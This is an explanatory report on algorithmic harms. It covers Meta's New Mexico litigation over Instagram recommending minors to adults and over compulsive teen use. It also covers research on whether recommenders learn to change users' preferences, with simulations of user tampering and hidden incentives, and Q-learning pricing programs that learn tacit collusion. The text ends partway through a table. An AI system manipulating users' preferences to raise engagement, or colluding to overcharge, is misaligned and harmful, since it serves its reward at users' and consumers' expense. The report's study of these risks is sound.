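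A simple rule could help men with a sexual interest in children find more of them. Suppose a system looks for people who follow the same accounts as a user, and suggests other accounts those people follow. A man follows twenty 13-year-old gymnasts. The girls' other followers are mostly their classmates and men like him, and both groups follow more girls of that age. The system suggests those girls, he follows several of them, and the system records a success. The rule doesn't consider age or motive. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it works just as well for someone whose interest is little girls.

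In June 2019 Meta's staff tested Instagram's recommendations and found that users who followed minors' accounts received suggestions of similar accounts, along with photos of teenagers on the Explore page. According to the document describing the test, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors.

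The 26% is hard to judge without the equivalent figure for ordinary adults, which the First Judicial District Court does not give. In March 2024, people aged 13 to 17 made up about 16% of Instagram's monthly users in New Mexico, so roughly the same share of randomly suggested accounts would have belonged to them. The comparison is crude because it uses a different year and a single state, and because a typical adult probably sees fewer teenagers than random suggestions would include. The 80% is weaker evidence because it comes from one employee's remark, with no method given. It is also a share of the connections that broke Meta's rules, so it doesn't show how many there were or how many of the adults would otherwise have found a child by searching.

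Neither figure measures how many children were harmed. An expert witness estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, but this covers every kind of technology. The state's own representative testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they typically threaten to expose a victim's nude pictures.

The causal link is still more direct here than anywhere else in the case. Meta tested what the recommender suggested, and an adult can't message a child he has never come across. The judge found that WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, did not contribute to the problem, because it doesn't recommend people or posts. The alternative is also easy to describe, since it is the same system with children's accounts left out of its suggestions to adult strangers.

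Meta presumably never wanted these connections, so the problem began as a failed proxy. But its staff knew about them by June 2019, and after that the company could hardly call the problem unforeseen.

### Meta's research on compulsive use

Meta's staff also studied what keeps teenagers on the apps. In a presentation from May 2020, they drew an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". They also described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward, because the part of the brain responsible for judgement is still developing. In a presentation from June 2023, staff noted that engagement terms influence the ranking teenagers see especially strongly.

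In August 2022, an internal study called "Late Night Use" reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. It also found that 7.4% used the app at times of night that would cut into most people's sleep.

Meta had no obvious reason to exaggerate these numbers. But problematic use is not a diagnosis, and a teenager who can't put the phone down may otherwise be well. Some of those awake at 2 a.m. may have picked up the phone because they couldn't sleep. The figures also cover use of the whole app, including notifications, autoplay, endless scrolling and visible like counts, which all encourage people to stay. The study doesn't show how much of the problem would remain if Instagram kept these features but listed posts in date order.

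### The estimate of one child in ten

Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science, testified that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He analysed the state's 2023 survey of school students, adjusted for the other risk factors it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature, prioritising studies with strong designs.

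Ward also estimated that 21% of the children who have at least one concern would have none without social media. Together the two figures imply that nearly half of the age group has a concern of some kind, so the category must be broad. He gave separate estimates for several problems.

| Problem | Share of cases attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
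| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

Epidemiologists call a share of this kind an attributable fraction. A common formula for it is

A = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed to the suspected cause, and R is their risk of the problem divided by the risk among everyone else. In the 2023 survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than other students to have symptoms of depression, which makes R = 1.36. If half of all students used it that much, A would be 0.18/1.18, or about 15%.

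This calculation treats the whole difference in risk as an effect of social media. If most of the difference has other causes, such as trouble at home that makes teenagers both unhappy and more likely to use their phones heavily, and the true R is 1.1, then A falls to about 5%. Ward's inputs were different, and the court did not list them, but he could adjust only for what the survey had asked, and any estimate of this type is similarly sensitive to unmeasured causes.

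A survey taken at one time also can't show whether the social media use or the depression came first. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression. Meta's expert witnesses Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi replied that the scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health.

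Even if Ward's numbers are right, they compare today's world with one in which children use no social media. In that world, children would be without YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat as well as Instagram, and without friends' messages and cruel comments as well as the ranking. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if Meta kept its apps and gave their algorithms a different objective.

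### Other causes, and experiments in quitting

Nobody in the case denied that young people in New Mexico are struggling. The share of high school students with persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over about the same period. These episodes rose fairly steadily from 2009, and faster around the time of the pandemic. Social media spread during those years, but many other things changed too.

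Both sides produced reports describing many influences on mental health, including genes, family, friends and neighbourhood. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, listed gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, social unrest, poverty, inequity and isolation among the proposed explanations for the recent decline in mental health. Their committee concluded that the research it reviewed did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Some teenagers could still be seriously harmed, because benefits to others could offset that harm in an average. The judge accepted that social media has benefits. It helps people keep in touch with friends and family, and it gives members of marginalised groups a community when they have no safe one offline.

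Experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes, because researchers choose at random who gives up social media. Twenge testified that people who quit or cut down become less lonely and less depressed. Such experiments are better evidence of causation than any survey, but participants know which group they are in, and someone who expects to feel better may report feeling better. Quitting may also be lonelier for one person whose friends stay than for a whole school that leaves together, in which case these experiments understate the benefit of everyone leaving.

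Quitting removes the whole app, so these experiments, like Ward's estimate, don't isolate the effect of the ranking. We still need an experiment that randomly assigns teenagers to feeds ranked for different objectives and measures their sleep, mood and compulsive use for several months. Meta is well placed to run it because it already tests product changes on random groups of users.

On current evidence, social media probably worsens the mental health of some teenagers, plausibly in part by reducing their sleep. The size of the effect is uncertain, and we don't know how much of it is due to ranking feeds for engagement.

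### What a court can establish

The First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis. The judge was guided by a jury instruction that says a cause must contribute to the harm and have a significant link to it, but need not be the only explanation. A company could meet that test whether it accounted for a tenth of a crisis or most of it.

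Meta argued that many factors harm teenagers' mental health. The judge agreed, but held that this was no defence. He compared New Mexico's teenagers to a victim with an unusually thin skull, whose attacker is liable for all the damage even if a healthier person would have suffered less. He also followed a California ruling on lead paint that held several manufacturers liable for a hazard they had created together.

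The judge found Ward's analysis reasonable and called the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. He pointed out that none of those experts regularly treats patients, although that has little bearing on how to read a statistical study. He also wrote that, even setting aside the testimony about percentages, Meta's practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. The ruling therefore doesn't depend on Ward's numbers, and it shouldn't count as an independent check on them.

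A trial is better than outside research at establishing what a company knew, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them under oath, and outside researchers can't. Without the lawsuit, Meta might never have disclosed the 2019 test of what Instagram recommended to groomers.

### What the court ordered and what it refused

In March a jury ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a penalty of $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s who used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The penalty is therefore for misleading people, so the jury did not have to decide how much depression Instagram causes.

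In August the judge added $567 million for a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share the responsibility.

He also set limits on how Meta treats users under 18 in New Mexico:

- They may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
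- Meta must stop most push notifications to them at night and during school hours.
- It must hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it.
- It may never recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with them.

Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users. The 1% of New Mexico's teenagers who spend the most time on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, and would reach the limit in less than three weeks. The five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

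The judge refused to order any change to the design of the algorithms (paragraphs 171–173). He found the state's requests "vague and aspirational" when they should have been objective and measurable. He said that granting them would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting a polluting factory into receivership to clean up its smoke. He also said it would change how Meta displays content, which would probably violate the First Amendment (the constitutional protection of free speech) and Section 230 (a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post).

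*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the state had also wanted Meta to remove features such as infinite scroll. The judge declined to order this, for similar reasons. He added that Meta's rivals use the same features, so restricting Meta alone could badly damage its ability to compete, and that rules for the whole industry have to come from legislators or the executive.

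Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could optimise its feed algorithms for education, give more weight to safety and wellbeing, or ask users more often what they value. It could also measure value over the long run. He found that Meta usually relied on very short experiments, which would miss harm that builds up over months.

None of these suggestions is yet a formula, because someone would have to decide how to measure wellbeing, and that measure would be another proxy. This helps explain why the judge could restrict recommendations of children's accounts to strangers but not the ranking of posts. Anyone with the records can check whether Instagram suggested a 14-year-old's account to an unconnected adult, but judging whether a feed serves that child's wellbeing requires a standard that the state did not supply.

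The ban on recommending minors depends on Meta knowing which users are minors. This is difficult because children lie about their age, and federal privacy law limits what data companies can collect from those under 13. The judge ordered Meta to improve its age estimates and to treat users as minors when it suspects that they are, but he called these measures "far from ideal or sufficient".

### The free-speech objection

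A feed consists mostly of other people's speech, and deciding what to show first resembles what a newspaper editor does. If a court can punish a company because its selection is too compelling, the company has a reason to remove lawful material that might upset somebody. Teenagers who depend on an online community could lose it. On this view, a lawsuit about a feed's "design" is really about its content, because a feed without content would not be addictive.

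The New Mexico judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because the state had sued over features, not posts. This is convincing for a notification at 3 a.m., which a company can withhold without changing anyone's posts, but less convincing for ranking. One precedent he cited was a 2024 federal appeals ruling that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own "expressive activity" and so fell outside Section 230, which covers only other people's content. But if ranking is a company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it. A critic of the platforms could reply that using a formula to predict clicks does not express an opinion.

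As a compromise, the judge held Meta liable for the harm but did not require it to change the ranking. This avoids a constitutional dispute, but the algorithm keeps the same objective.

### Los Angeles and the settlement with 47 states

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The judge has refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report. A jury can consider one person's history, which a state-wide estimate can't take into account, but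 we can learn little from one verdict about how common such cases are.

In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That is an average of about $360 million per state, well below the $942 million that New Mexico won in its two trials. The agreement ended the trial before a verdict on whether the platforms had caused the harm. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and risk of continuing a trial, so the payment is not evidence of causation.

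### Action in the European Union

The European Commission is asking for the kind of change that the New Mexico judge refused to order. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to wellbeing. In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out the case against TikTok, and in July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) did the same for Meta. The Commission considers that both companies ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the apps at night, and offered time-management tools that are too easy to dismiss.

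The European Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms its findings against a company, it can fine that company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings against TikTok "categorically false and entirely meritless".

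Some people who share the Commission's concern doubt that its case will survive in court. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that a sanction requires a rule clear enough for a company to know in advance what it must do. The Digital Services Act does not define addictive design or mention autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on the subject. The earlier case against X took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision, and a similar delay would mean no binding decision on Meta or TikTok until 2027 or later. Morgan thinks the findings make more sense as an opening move in a negotiation. The phrase "less engagement-oriented" also doesn't specify how low the weighting of engagement must be, a fault the New Mexico judge found in the state's requests.

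New legislation could make the rules clearer. The Commission's proposals for a KIDS Act and a Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let users turn off features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). This may achieve little if users have to find the setting themselves, since the Commission has criticised parental controls for demanding time and skill. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

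## Do recommendation algorithms change people to make them more predictable?

In simulations, recommendation algorithms have learned to change users' preferences because users with the changed preferences click more. Nobody has shown that a recommender in public use does this. But the ordinary tests companies use to choose between versions of an algorithm could favour versions that change preferences, even when the algorithm itself is optimised only for the next click.

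The idea is best known from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks, which he describes as "a few lines of code", learns to change people's preferences rather than simply show them what they already like. The change makes people more predictable, so the algorithm can show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

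The claim has three parts, and it needs all of them:

1. Recommendations change what people want.
2. Some of those changes lead to more clicks later.
3. The algorithm is built in a way that lets it find those changes and pursue them.

A feed can change people as a side effect of how it ranks posts. In the experiment on X, for example, the ranked feed moved some users' political views to the right, but that doesn't show that the ranking favoured conservative posts because users whose views had shifted would click more.

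An algorithm that maximises clicks gains from people who reliably click on something the platform has plenty of. Predictability alone is not enough, because someone who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable.

### How far ahead the algorithm looks

An algorithm's horizon is how far into the future it counts reward. Suppose a recommender can show a user either balanced or extreme items. The user clicks a balanced item with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks the first extreme item with probability 0.3, but seeing it changes her, so she clicks later extreme items with probability 0.8.

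| Items shown | Expected clicks, all balanced | Expected clicks, all extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A myopic algorithm, which counts only the next click, chooses balanced items because 0.5 is more than 0.3. An algorithm that counts all ten steps chooses extreme items. In this example, counting just two steps is enough to change the choice.

Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. If the user keeps scrolling indefinitely, extreme items earn a higher discounted total in this example whenever γ is above 0.4.

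Using a myopic algorithm doesn't fully protect the user. Suppose the algorithm picks at random 10% of the time to keep testing, and half of those random picks are extreme. About 40% of users will then see at least one extreme item within ten steps. Those users now click extreme items more often than balanced ones, so a myopic algorithm that tracks each person's current habits will show them almost nothing but extreme items, even though the random picks, not the optimisation, changed their habits.

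### A test that looks further ahead than the algorithm

Now suppose the company runs an A/B test of two myopic versions. Version A estimates click rates correctly and starts with balanced items. Version B overestimates the chance of a click on an unfamiliar extreme item, putting it at 0.55 instead of 0.3, so it shows extreme items from the start.

After one item, A leads B by 50 clicks to 30 for every hundred users. After ten items, B leads by 750 to 500. If the test runs for ten items, the company keeps B and probably concludes that B is better at guessing what people like. Neither version is built to increase later clicks, but the test selects for them because it compares total clicks over all ten items.

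Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in general in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when an algorithm could score higher by doing something, such as changing its users, but behaves as if it didn't have that option. A change in the training method can then lead the algorithm to use the option, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

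Krueger and colleagues tested agents on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses the agent a full point in the next round. An agent that counts only the current round should always defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on the current round's reward.

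Population-based training resembles a long series of A/B tests, since both keep whatever scored best over a period. This is only an analogy, because Krueger and colleagues did not study any company's tests.

They also found that setting an agent's horizon to a single step does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs with this setting and no outer loop. The agent usually repeated its last move, so cooperating now tended to coincide with the benefits of having cooperated before, and Q-learning wrongly attributed those benefits to the current move.

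Their last experiment used a toy news recommender. Seeing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately than those without it, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The mix can change without anyone's interests changing, because a site that drives away the readers it can't predict ends up with a more predictable audience.

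Krueger and colleagues stress that some shift was bound to happen in this simulation because they had built it in. They found that the outer loop increased the shift, but only for recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

They tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. The invented A/B test suggests one way such a remedy can fail. Suppose the company reassigns every user to A or B at random before each item, and changed users still click balanced items half the time. Over ten steps, B gets about 0.70 clicks per item and A gets 0.50, because only B shows the extreme items that changed users like.

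### Simulated users who can be polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether an algorithm that optimises for long-term results would learn by itself to change users' opinions. In their causal diagram of a recommender, a recommendation can lead directly to a click, or it can change the user's opinions and so affect later clicks. If the algorithm can get more clicks by changing opinions, it may learn to do so, which they call user tampering.

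Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation with five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the recommender showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They took this rule from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

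A Q-learning algorithm then made 30 recommendations to one user at a time. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with partisan users who were not part of its training. The algorithm had no side to push the centrist user towards, and recommended what that user already liked.

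The algorithm therefore used the lever where there was one and left it alone where there wasn't. But it gained little by doing so. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the algorithm kept converging on manipulation although a mostly harmless policy was nearly as good. It could equally be a reason for calm, because a real learner might never detect such a small advantage among millions of noisy clicks. (The crude rule isn't a perfectly clean comparison either, as its random phase also polarised some users by accident.)

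The result depends heavily on the simulation's rule for how users change. If articles from the other side had made people more moderate, the algorithm would have had no incentive to show those articles in the second quarter. The simulation is good evidence of what Q-learning does when it can change users in ways that help it meet its objective, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether recommendations can change real readers in those ways.

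### Estimating the change before release

Russell also co-authored a more cautious follow-up, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people before they release it.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could point in any direction on a circle. The users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and in two regions of the circle they chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. The researchers trained one recommender that counted only immediate reward and another that counted reward over the whole interaction. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at that moment, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

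| Tastes used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that users would have found worthless before it changed them. The myopic recommender changed users in the same direction, but less.

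For the last column, Carroll and colleagues changed the objective to reward items that scored well on all three measures. The users then stayed much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, enough for a company to notice, and it left engagement lower than with the myopic recommender.

Companies can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. The network overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's total across the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order, which is what a company would need to choose between them.

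Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a setting in which manipulation would help the recommender meet its objective. They also wrote that no one had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users.

### The sceptics' case

In online debates about Russell's passage, most sceptics accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could change people to make them more predictable, but doubted that this was already happening. Changing what people want is difficult, so any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want. Some apparent changes of preference also just reflect new information. A viewer who discovers a cookery channel will click on its next video, but she may have liked cooking all along.

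Most recommenders also optimised only for the short term. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) still describes it as common in the industry to predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item and to show the item with the highest probability. Such a system isn't directly rewarded for accepting fewer clicks today in exchange for more next month.

An algorithm may also favour extreme content without optimising over a long horizon. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025) cites research in which people shared and consumed more of the content that stirred strong emotions, a habit that predates recommenders. If the user in the worked example had clicked her first extreme item with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, a myopic algorithm would have chosen extreme items immediately. She might end up just as extreme, but we would not need Russell's explanation to account for it.

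A feed full of extreme posts is therefore weak evidence for his claim. Better evidence would be a recommender that keeps showing people items they are unlikely to click, as the simulated one did in its second quarter, and then gets more clicks afterwards. Routine exploration could look the same, unless the items were consistently ones that changed people.

### Audits of radicalisation on YouTube

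Most audits of YouTube test a related idea, the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme as someone keeps watching. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts, or bots, to copy real people's viewing histories. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules.

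Across 125 histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those the real people had watched. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

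Other audits also found small effects. According to *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), YouTube rarely recommended alternative and extremist channels, and often to people who already subscribed to them. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* reports that YouTube's recommendations narrow the range of views people see, but lead at most a small minority into extremist rabbit holes. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), however, argues that some earlier audits probably underestimated how often the algorithm leads people towards radical content, and that studies of real users can't separate the algorithm's influence from other causes.

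These audits are strong evidence against the idea that the recommender steadily moves ordinary viewers towards extremism, but weaker evidence against Russell's claim, because a bot has no preferences to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure a person's preference as the gap between what that person watched and what a bot watched by following recommendations. If YouTube had already changed someone's tastes before the study began, this method would attribute the result to the person's own preference. YouTube also substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, and the viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, so the study provides little evidence about the system Russell had in mind.

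Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by running experiments with people. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people got three suggestions from the same side and one from the other, while others got two from each. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

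The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Because Liu and colleagues made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, the result doesn't depend on how YouTube's algorithm worked that year. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and they say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul reports that the researchers behind another YouTube study warned that even low levels of amplification could do damage across YouTube's many users.

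### Long horizons in deployed recommenders

For years, some companies have used algorithms that optimise over long horizons, though mostly for narrow tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Facebook used it to decide whether to send or drop some notifications, with a reward for activity and a penalty for each message sent. The shopping site Taobao used it to promote new products, but the algorithm's horizon covered the product's early life, not the shopper's future behaviour.

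YouTube is the best-documented case. In 2019 the New Statesman reported that Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, had said of a new algorithm called Reinforce, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, and in this system it meant a summary of the user's watch history, so the remark may not be the admission it sounds like. YouTube wanted to broaden people's tastes so that they would spend longer on the site. It was still trying to change what people watch for its own benefit, though not by making them extreme.

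According to Rawat, the system was only one of several that nominated videos for a separate model to rank. It counted reward over 4 to 10 hours, long enough to encourage a binge but short for a change in someone's politics. Its main improvement raised watch time by 0.85%, but the published tests don't show whether counting future reward contributed to the gain or whether anyone's preferences changed.

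Interest has grown since then, but *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move from existing systems to reinforcement learning costly and risky. Pinterest found a way to optimise for later engagement without making that move. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict what a user will do later in a session, such as saving or downloading other images, and add those predictions to the ranking score. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. In the tests on search, related images and notifications, the existing rankers had predicted only immediate engagement.

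One of Pinterest's new rewards gives extra weight to engagement with items unlike anything in a user's established interests. In a live test, this raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content by 0.18%. Pinterest rewards the recommender for widening people's interests because it expects them to come back more often. This is close to the mechanism Russell describes, but it pushes people towards variety. As with the cookery channel, it is hard to say how many of these users acquired a new interest and how many discovered content for an old one.

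Pinterest's experience also shows that a longer horizon can protect users. An early version of another reward penalised images that people opened and quickly abandoned, and it improved the home feed's overall figures. When Pinterest measured the effects for longer, it found that less active users were engaging less and returning less often, so it adjusted the reward.

### How much of the claim holds for real systems?

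There is reasonable evidence that recommendations can change people. In the seven-week experiment on X, people who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative. Liu and colleagues, however, found no change in attitudes after a single session. The evidence that such changes lead to more clicks is much weaker. The people who switched feeds on X also became more engaged, but this may have been simply because they found the ranked feed more interesting.

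Almost all the evidence that algorithms learn to produce these changes comes from simulations. Russell presented his claim as fact when nobody had demonstrated it, and it did not describe the typical recommender of the time well. It describes Pinterest's methods better. Pinterest's A/B tests run for three to four weeks and measure time spent and return visits, so they favour a version that raises these measures, whether it does so by changing users or by understanding them. Meta has run much shorter experiments, which an expert in the New Mexico case criticised for missing slow harms. Such short experiments would also leave less time for slow changes in preference to improve the results.

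A platform could find out by extending such a test for a few weeks, showing both groups the same randomly chosen items and comparing their clicks. The two groups should choose alike if the winning version had only been better at guessing people's tastes. A difference would mean that the recommender had changed people, and the platform could then check whether that change accounted for the extra clicks.

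## Can pricing algorithms learn to overcharge without being told to?

In simulations, pricing programs whose only instruction is to maximise their own profit have learned to charge well above the competitive price. They never communicate, and each keeps its price high because a cut would set off a short price war. It is less clear whether programs in real markets do the same. In German local markets with two rival petrol stations, margins rose where both appear to have adopted pricing software, but the economists who studied them had to infer which stations used the software and could not examine it.

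Economists usually compare a high price with the one that sellers would reach by competing, and call anything above that a supra-competitive price.

### A table of estimated values

Most of the research uses Q-learning, the same method that polarised simulated news readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each cell holds a number, Q, which estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation and acting as well as possible afterwards. The discount factor, γ, determines how much less later profit counts.

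The table starts with rough guesses. After each action, the program corrects one cell, using the profit it has just earned (π) and the row it has landed in. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give the formula, which amounts to

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (π + γ × highest Q in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95. The program charges a high price in a cell whose value is 5.00, earns 0.32, and lands in a row whose highest value is 6.00. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 5.15, so the program now rates the high price slightly better than before.

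Like a bandit, the program sometimes chooses at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest number in its row. The chance of a random choice falls as the program learns, and in period t it is e^(−βt), where β is very small. With β = 0.000004, that chance is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Learning is slow because the program has to try each cell many times before its estimates are any good.

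### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues put two of these programs in a simulated market. They sold similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make, and customers could buy from either seller or not buy at all. In every period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above 1.93, the price a monopolist would set for both products.

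Each program's input was the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Its only reward was its own profit. It started with no information about customers or costs, and it was never instructed to cooperate.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each. They stopped a run once neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods. They then measured success with an index,

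Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate the two benchmarks as 0.2229 and 0.3375 per seller. One common result was for both programs to settle on a price of 1.78. At that price each seller earns about 0.323, so Δ is (0.323 − 0.2229)/0.1146, or about 0.87. Profit is 45% higher than under competition.

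Across all the settings, the average index was between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Giving one seller lower costs reduced the index only a little. Among the market changes they tried with two or three sellers, the index fell most when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random, but it was still far above zero.

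In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the original code in another programming language and again found gains of 70–90%. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the replication used the same simulated market and didn't test whether that market is realistic. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) let the programs see whether demand was high or low before they set a price. Programs that put a high weight on future profit charged the same high price in both conditions. Those that gave it a medium weight charged less when demand was high, which an investigator could easily mistake for competition.

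### Why neither program cuts its price

If both sellers charge 1.78, either could take customers from the other by charging a little less. A smaller version of the market, with only two prices, shows why a program might learn not to. Den Boer and colleagues give the seller's profit in each case:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
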